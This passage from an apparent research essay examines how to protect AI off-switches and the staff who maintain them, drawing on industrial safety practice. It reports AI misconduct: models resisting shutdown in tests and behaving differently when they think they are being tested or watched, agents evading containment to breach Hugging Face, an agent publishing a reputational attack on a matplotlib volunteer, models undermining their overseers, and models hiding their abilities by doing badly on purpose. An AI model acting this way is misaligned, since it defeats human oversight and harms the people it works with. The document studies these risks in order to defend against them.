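Chen's team tried to control the belief by telling GPT-4.1 either that it was working in a live system or that the scenario was fictional. Across 400 scenarios, it took harmful actions in 21.25% when told the system was live and 18.75% when told the scenario was fictional. The difference is in the same direction but amounts to only ten scenarios. Adjusting a setting that controls the randomness of the model's output changed the rate by as much as 1.5 percentage points, so much of the gap could be chance. The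 model also may not have believed what it was told.

Better tests would be harder for models to recognise as tests. Biyani's team had other models judge whether each of their tests looked like an evaluation, and the ones built from real developers' conversations were significantly less recognisable than those built from standard benchmarks. If the models had been resisting shutdown less because they suspected a test, they should have resisted more in the tests built from developers' conversations. Two of the models resisted more in those tests than on the benchmark that produced the least resistance, but DeepSeek's resisted less. The tests also involved different kinds of work, so the comparison is only suggestive.

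The effect of being watched is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which models behaved differently when told that nobody was monitoring them. In another study, telling one model that the user would later read its work raised its rate of scheming by up to 25 percentage points. Until researchers understand why the results differ, a model's rate of resistance in a test is weaker evidence of safety or danger than it appears.

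### What has happened outside the laboratory

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues caution in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial test will not necessarily do so in use. Few records of real use concern shutdown. Rogelberg reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases, about 0.4% of the transcripts, in which a system acted against its user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert. The count includes every kind of misconduct, whether or not it involved shutdown.

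In the most serious incident so far, OpenAI's agents evaded the controls meant to contain them and breached Hugging Face. Independent investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated program was scoring their work, not to avoid shutdown, though Perez treats the breach as proof that resistance to being halted is no longer confined to the laboratory. The agents sent their roughly 70,000 messages to one another, and Perez reports no finding that they put pressure on a staff member.

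Perez found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 AI incidents, but this finding also needs careful reading. He drew the cases from a public database and had two language models from rival laboratories classify them independently, under rules he had fixed in advance. Stops were more common among the more autonomous systems.

The 80% does not mean that the other safeguards failed or that any system resisted. Many of the cases involve deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring, where the harm may be complete before anyone could act. The database also collects incidents that caused harm, so it tends to omit malfunctions that somebody stopped in time. Suppose AI systems malfunction 10,000 times, and staff stop 9,000 of the malfunctions before any harm occurs and 200 of the remaining 1,000 after harm has begun. Nobody intervened in 80% of the cases in the database, even though people stopped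 92% of all the malfunctions. Two models can also misread a short news report in the same way.

### GPT-4o and its users

Users have persuaded a company to restore a withdrawn model, with no sign that the model tried to bring this about. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o's warm manner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The protest delayed the model's retirement from ChatGPT by about six months, until February 2026.

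OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was a commercial decision, not a response to an emergency, and restoring the model cost the company little. The people who objected were customers, not the staff who would carry out a shutdown. Still, the case shows that a system can acquire defenders simply by being pleasant to use, and that their objections can lead a company to reverse a decision. There is no public evidence that GPT-4o encouraged the protest. An AI trying to avoid shutdown might need to do no more than GPT-4o did, and a company would find it very hard to distinguish it from one that wasn't trying.

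### An agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent put public pressure on a volunteer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps decide which contributions the project accepts. By his account, the agent then looked into his background and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and tried to damage his reputation.

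The agent was not facing shutdown, and Shambaugh looked after software, not a safeguard. But his position was like that of a safeguard's maintainer in one respect, because the agent needed his approval to reach its goal. The project did not accept the code, and the post drew attention to the agent's conduct. Outsiders cannot verify what the agent's anonymous operator had told it to do, so it is unclear how much of this was the agent's own doing. The case is good evidence that an agent in ordinary use can single out an individual and publish an attack on them, but not that such an attack works.

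### No hardware case among these

No AI system in these tests and incidents got anyone to weaken a hardware shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists the manipulation of human operators among seven warning signs that people are losing control of an AI, and reports that all seven have appeared in some form, in experiments and in real use. It also says that hard evidence of AI's potential to escape control does not yet exist. Its warning scale has five levels, the first of which covers behaviour seen only in research. Models' attempts to sway people over a shutdown would so far belong at that level.

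AI models have had little opportunity to get technicians to disable shutdown hardware. Chips that need permission to run are still a proposal, and most AI shutdowns rely on software, so few technicians maintain a device that an AI would benefit from disabling. A case could also go unnoticed. If a technician skipped a test after an assistant had described it as unnecessary, the incident report would probably record a missed test and might not mention the assistant.

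## Defences and how well they have worked

Nobody has yet had to protect a hardware off-switch from a persuasive AI system, so the defences with a track record come from factories, refineries and transport. Their designers mostly meant to guard against haste, habit and honest mistakes. California's safety rule for oil refineries, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, ranks safeguards from most to least effective. Changes that remove a hazard come first, followed by barriers that work without being activated, then equipment that must activate, and finally procedures that people have to follow. Most defences against pressure on maintainers are procedures, which the rule ranks as least effective.

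### Removing the reason to bypass

Workers have little reason to disable a safeguard if they can do the whole job with it in place. For setup and repair, a manufacturer can provide a separate operating mode, such as one in which the machine moves slowly and only while the operator holds down a control. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, requires designers to make the interlock harder to defeat and to look for and reduce any incentive to defeat it.

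Germany's accident insurers built a scheme to address the incentive to bypass machine safeguards. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes a matrix for assessing that incentive, an app with the same purpose, examples of good machine design, and training material for companies and labour inspectors. In an assessment of this kind, the assessor goes through the jobs people do on a machine, such as clearing a jam, and considers what they would gain by disabling the safeguard for each one, such as time or a better view of the work. If a job is impossible while the safeguard is working, even conscientious staff have a strong incentive to defeat it, and the remedy is to change the machine.

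There is little evidence on whether the scheme has reduced defeating. DGUV's 2015 account lists what the insurers produced but doesn't report what happened in the factories that used it. DGUV's later survey gives some idea of how far the thinking has spread. In it, 56.3% of respondents said their companies considered defeating when they bought new machines, which is when DGUV thinks prevention works best, and 22.6% said theirs did not.

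The survey also asked which measures do most to prevent defeating, and respondents could choose several:

| Measure | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Intelligent safeguards | 72.4% |
| Clear commitment by management | 66.9% |
| Safeguards that are harder to defeat | 53.5% |
| Tougher action by management after an incident | 48.8% |
| More regular safety instruction | 43.8% |
| Safeguards that are easier to work with | 41.5% |
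| Coverage in briefings on each machine | 36.8% |
| Machines that need less maintenance | 29.3% |

These figures are opinions, mostly from safety professionals, and do not measure how well anything worked. "Intelligent safeguards" include control systems that detect when somebody has defeated a safeguard, and cameras that can tell a person from a machine. Some respondents may have chosen them because they sounded promising, without having used one.

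For AI hardware, the nearest equivalent to a safe repair mode would be an off-switch that technicians could test without interrupting the computing. An AI system could then no longer truthfully cite the interruption as a reason to delay the test. Fewer maintainers would also have a complaint for an AI to exploit, which matters if they are like the petition signers, who were easier to spur into acting on views they already held than to persuade of new ones. A convenient safeguard gives less protection against a false belief, such as the one about gas washes at Sterigenics.

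### Controls on bypassing

Some bypasses are unavoidable. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, allows them only if the plant has other measures to make up for the missing protection, limits who can set a bypass, and uses an alarm or a procedure to make sure operators know when one is active.

According to AIChE, many companies manage a bypass with a permit or treat it as a temporary change to the plant. In both cases, someone reviews the hazard and an authorised person approves the bypass. California's refinery rule requires employers to document certain details before making a change, including the technical reason for it, its possible effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. AIChE adds that staff should note every active bypass in the unit's logbook and discuss it at shift changes.

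Time limits matter because one forgotten bypass can disable a trip for longer than many planned ones combined. Suppose a plant bypasses a trip 50 times a year for two hours of testing, which leaves it without the trip for 100 hours, or about 1.1% of the year. If a technician forgets to remove one bypass and nobody notices for 15 days, that adds another 4.1%. A timer that ends any bypass after four hours would reduce the addition to less than 0.05%.

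At the Rotterdam refinery, operators avoided the timer by using the older manual switches. AIChE reports that after the fire, the company changed all its untimed bypass switches to require a supervisor's key. The study that found five minutes to be long enough also came after the fire. If the company had done it when it fitted the timer, it could have shown the operators the results, or lengthened the limit if they were right that it was too short. AIChE advises participants in hazard reviews to ask whether a time limit is reasonable, since it must give staff time to start the process without leaving time for an accident.

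Requiring a supervisor's key involves a second person in the decision, but that person still has to understand the hazard. The Sterigenics supervisor controlled access with a password, but he gave it to the technicians because he had made the same mistake they had.

Alarms have a similar weakness. An alarm that stays on during a bypass can remind people that the bypass is in place, but they may miss it among the other alarms in the control room. Perez describes a release of toxic gas that killed four workers at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. Alarms had warned the control room of high pressure, but the staff attributed the high pressure to a common, long-standing problem with the equipment.

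Proof tests are periodic checks meant to reveal hidden faults in a safeguard. California requires refineries to record the date of each equipment test, the inspector's name, the equipment's serial number and the result. Such records make a skipped test easier to spot, whether the technician forgot it or somebody talked them out of it. They would not have exposed the fault at Buncefield, where testing left the switch unable to work. A test of an off-switch therefore needs to end with somebody confirming, at the device itself, that it is back in service.

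California also requires refineries to carry out a safety review before restarting after a partial or unplanned shutdown, with the help of an operator who works in the affected unit. The reviewers must confirm that the equipment works and that safe procedures are in place before hazardous material goes back in. Such a review at Rotterdam might have revealed that the standby pump was out of service.

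Aviation regulators go further by requiring repairs before a restart. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. It lifted the order in November 2020, but each aircraft still needed a list of corrections before it could fly again. Perez notes that the grounding order set no date for the fleet's return, so an airline could not return its aircraft to service just by waiting. He found no comparable sequence in AI governance.

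### Two people and the same mistake

In nuclear weapons work, the two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon. Both people must be authorised, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. This is stricter than requiring a second signature, which a manager can give without seeing the equipment. If the rule were applied to an AI off-switch, an AI would have to influence two people instead of one.

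The two-person rule makes an off-switch safer when it applies to disabling the switch, but less safe when it applies to using it. Suppose two technicians judge independently, and each wrongly accepts an unsafe bypass 10% of the time. If both must agree, an unsafe bypass is approved 1% of the time, compared with 19% if either can approve it alone. Suppose each technician also recognises a real emergency 90% of the time. If either can order a stop, it happens in 99% of emergencies, compared with 81% if both must agree.

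These figures assume that people judge independently, but shared information can undermine that independence, just as the shared belief did at Sterigenics. On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The fire endangered 19 workers and sent more than 15,000 residents to hospital for medical attention, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (CSB, 2015). The refinery's measurements of the pipe's thickness came only from components high in silicon, which corrode slowly, but the component that failed was low in silicon (CSB, 2015). Staff had applied the measurements to the whole pipe and concluded that it could stay in service until 2016.

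More reviewers with the same measurements would probably have agreed. Only a measurement elsewhere on the pipe could have changed the conclusion. After the fire, Chevron inspected all 4,600 components in the unit that were vulnerable to this kind of corrosion, and found four that were corroding faster than the piping next to them.

An AI system that advises both reviewers could also become a shared source of error. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem using the example of RobotCorp, a fictional maker of industrial robots that wants an AI agent to write its software. Two people would review any change that affects safety. The engineer who gave the agent the task could not be a reviewer, and the agent's explanation of its work would stay hidden during the first review.

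Barrett and colleagues describe several ways this could fail. The agent writes the short description that comes with each change, which could influence a reviewer even when the full explanation is hidden. Two independent reviewers could both miss a well-disguised fault. The company would also use several automated checking tools, but if they all miss the same faults, they are no better than one. If the agent had helped to build the tools, they might miss the same faults it does. The researchers propose a trial to compare how many faults reviewers catch with and without the agent's explanation, but nobody has run it yet.

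Even a reviewer with separate information may stop paying attention. Perez describes exercises in which AI models tried to undermine the people overseeing them. The evaluators' fading attention and growing trust contributed as much to the models' success as the models' own skill did.

The second person who checks a hardware off-switch should look at the device or take a separate reading. Someone who only reads the first technician's report, or a summary that an AI wrote for both of them, adds little to the check.

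### Checking who is asking

A person who receives a request by email or telephone can confirm it through a channel that the sender did not choose. A help-desk agent might hang up and call the employee on the number in the company directory. An impostor who controls one channel usually cannot answer on the other. A callback would probably have exposed the impostor in the Clorox case.

This defence does not depend on staff spotting a convincing fake, which is a considerable advantage given how little the phishing lessons reduced clicks in the hospital trial. If an AI system can read and send messages inside a company, the second route has to be one it cannot reach, such as a conversation in person.

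A callback confirms who made a request but cannot show that the request is a good idea. The request at Sterigenics was genuine, and the supervisor would have confirmed it. A callback also wouldn't help if an AI had persuaded a real manager, because the manager would tell the technician to go ahead.

Checking a request takes time, so it suits requests to disable a safeguard better than requests to stop a machine. Britain's railways once warned drivers of danger ahead with small explosive charges that went off under the wheels. Under a London railway's 1898 rules, which Perez consulted, a driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as another danger signal. A sensible rule for an off-switch would likewise default to safety, leaving the switch connected whenever staff could not confirm a request to disable it.

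Stop orders that nobody checks can also cause harm. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an AI agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A brief pause is easy to reverse if the order turns out to be false, but deleting files and handing over control are hard to undo. One solution is to let an unconfirmed request pause a system but require confirmation for anything more.

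### The authority to stop work

In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that protects workers from retaliation if they refuse a task they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. California's refinery rule, introduced after the Chevron fire, gives employees a similar right to refuse and the right to recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge. Both rights extend to contractors' employees, who might otherwise worry more about losing their jobs. Workers can also report hazards anonymously, and the employer must reply to written reports within 30 days.

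The Chevron fire is a reason to doubt that formal authority is enough. In theory, the refinery's workers already had the right to stop an operation they thought was unsafe, but surveys found they were reluctant to use it, according to East Bay Express' *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond*. Investigators also criticised a safety culture in which management encouraged staff to keep a unit running despite hazardous leaks.

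The refinery's materials engineer and an inspector had asked the company to replace the corroding pipe during a planned shutdown in 2011. The planners refused because no data showed that the pipe would fail within five years. Their rules also excluded any inspection that existing data did not justify, even one meant to collect the missing data. In March 2012, five months before the fire, a company expert visited and found that the refinery was not carrying out the recommended inspections. He had little authority to enforce them and did not meet the refinery's senior managers. The CSB concluded that the company had left the job of persuading management to employees who could neither make the decision nor pay for the work.

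EHS Today's *CSB Proposes Major Changes to California's Process Safety Management Regulations* reports that, beyond a right for individuals, the Chemical Safety Board wanted the regulator to recognise safety representatives chosen from the workforce, with legal authority to stop unsafe work. A representative would be easier to approach than a manager, and would not have to risk a career on a single decision. California is still revising its approach. The changes proposed in the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's notice *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2026) are meant to clarify how employers must let employees take part in safety work. A California Legislature analysis of a separate bill, SB 966, describes a deadline of 1 April 2027 for employers to introduce stop-work procedures.

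Pilots provide further evidence that people may not use the authority they have. Pilots are allowed to break off a landing and climb away, and the rules require them to do so when their approach to the runway is unstable. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots did this in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

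For AI hardware, stop-work authority would help most if it included contractors and covered both using the off-switch and refusing to bypass or reset it. An AI may be better at debating than a technician, but the technician is harder to persuade if they can refuse without having to win the argument.

### Treating AI as an insider

AI companies already use some defences, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms. Defences aimed specifically at AI systems that influence staff are mostly still proposals.

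One proposal borrows from personnel security, the work of protecting an organisation from people it trusts. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by acting in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition applies equally well to an AI. They suggest assessing human and AI insiders on the same characteristics, such as how much access they have, how well they conceal what they do, and whether an outsider is directing them.

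Most known human insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, so hiring checks could not have caught them. By analogy, a company should not rely only on the tests it ran before giving an AI access. Martin and Mercer also warn that people may trust a system too much because it is nearly always right, which would make one damaging falsehood easier to miss. This could well happen to a technician whose AI assistant had given good advice for months.

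Personnel security is unproven as a remedy. Martin and Mercer acknowledge that the evidence for many of its established practices is limited, and that specialists already struggle to manage human insiders. They add that most personnel security specialists are not thinking about AI, and most AI experts are not thinking about insiders.

Pistillo and colleagues make a similar proposal for the US government and its contractors. Most official definitions of an insider refer to a person, so existing programmes may not cover an AI model that has access to sensitive systems. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that agencies test models under adversarial conditions before using them, monitor them continuously, and decide in advance what behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access.

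Existing programmes could more easily cover a technician misled by an AI, because official definitions include people who do harm unwittingly. One US government guide counts failure to follow maintenance procedures as a form of sabotage. Investigators might therefore identify the technician who skipped a test but never consider the AI assistant that recommended skipping it. A question about what advice the technician received, and from what source, would be simple to add to an incident report.

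### Safety cases that include manipulation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind has published one on the risk that models used inside the company will scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals that people did not intend. Dassanayake and colleagues propose that safety cases for AI used inside a company should also cover the risk that it will manipulate employees. A developer could argue that a model cannot manipulate staff, that the company's controls would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try.

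The first argument is the easiest to test, but the standard of proof is demanding. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example, 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than one attempt in a thousand on each task. To show that, a company would need about 4,600 attempts with no successes. Realistic tests of manipulation also need human participants. If a trial had only 22 participants, as Hofling's did, and all of them resisted, the true success rate could still be as high as 19% at the same level of confidence. A capable model might also hide its ability by deliberately doing badly.

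The second argument depends on measures that limit what the AI can tell employees, detect manipulation, and prepare employees to resist it. A company would have to show that these measures work against a model that is trying to defeat them. Dassanayake and colleagues consider current evidence for the third argument largely insufficient, because a model that behaves well in a test may have recognised that it was being tested.

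The RobotCorp study found that a careful safety case can leave this risk out. Over 12 weeks, a small team with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy drafted a case that the coding agent would be safe to use. They then compared it with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. They were surprised to find they had not considered that the AI might exert a malign influence over employees or make a malicious employee more capable.

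The omission may result from how they divided up the problem. Their analysis of scheming had one branch for harm through the software the agent wrote and another for harm the agent did directly to the company's systems. An employee who did something dangerous on the agent's advice would not clearly belong to either branch. Hiding the agent's explanations from reviewers protects one decision from the agent's influence, but the case did not address the problem in general.

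The omission shows that specialists looking for ways an AI could cause harm can still overlook the people who work with it. These specialists noticed the omission only when they compared their work with guidance from another field. RobotCorp is fictional and its safety case was an unfinished draft, so the example does not show how often real companies make the same mistake.

Barrett and colleagues also propose testing whether the person who makes the final decision understands the safety case. That person would have to explain the argument, predict what would happen in new circumstances and challenge its weak points. A similar test might have exposed the Sterigenics supervisor's misunderstanding. The researchers have designed such tests but not tried them.

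### What needless stops cost

Making a machine easier to stop usually means people will sometimes stop it without good reason. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it. Perez reports that one British rail operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

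Modern trains reduce this problem by limiting what the passenger alarm does. If a passenger uses it between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides where to stop. This creates another problem when nobody answers the alarm. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground. The passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 climbed out onto the track. Workers who can only recommend a shutdown are in a similar position, and may give up on the official route if nobody responds.

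Needless stops also give staff a reason to disable the safeguard, so a more sensitive device can protect people less. Suppose one monitor detects 95% of dangerous events when it is active, and staff bypass it 1% of the time. Overall, it catches about 94% of them. A more sensitive monitor detects 99%, but it raises so many false alarms that staff bypass it 10% of the time, so it catches only 89%. These numbers are invented, but any plant that knows how often its staff bypass a monitor could do the same calculation.

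Engineers can often reduce false trips without missing more real dangers by combining several sensors. In the following example, each sensor has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling danger during a start-up, and a 5% chance of missing a danger that is really there:

| When the machine stops | Chance of a needless stop | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor signals danger | 5% | 5% |
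| Either of two sensors does | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Both of two sensors do | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three sensors do | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The last arrangement does better than a single sensor on both counts only if the sensors fail independently. For example, three monitors that read the same AI-written log might all be wrong.

Smaller stops can also disrupt less work, as when OpenAI's Control Room stops one job while others continue. Staff have less reason to resist a stop that loses an hour's work than one that shuts down a whole building. But a small stop is enough only if the danger is confined to the part it stops.

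Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate what false alarms would cost RobotCorp. They plan a drill in which the company would set off a real alarm and shut the agent down, recording how long the shutdown took and how often the alarm sounded when nothing was wrong. A team responsible for an AI off-switch could keep the same two records. If false alarms became more frequent, the team could fix the cause before staff started looking for a way around the switch.
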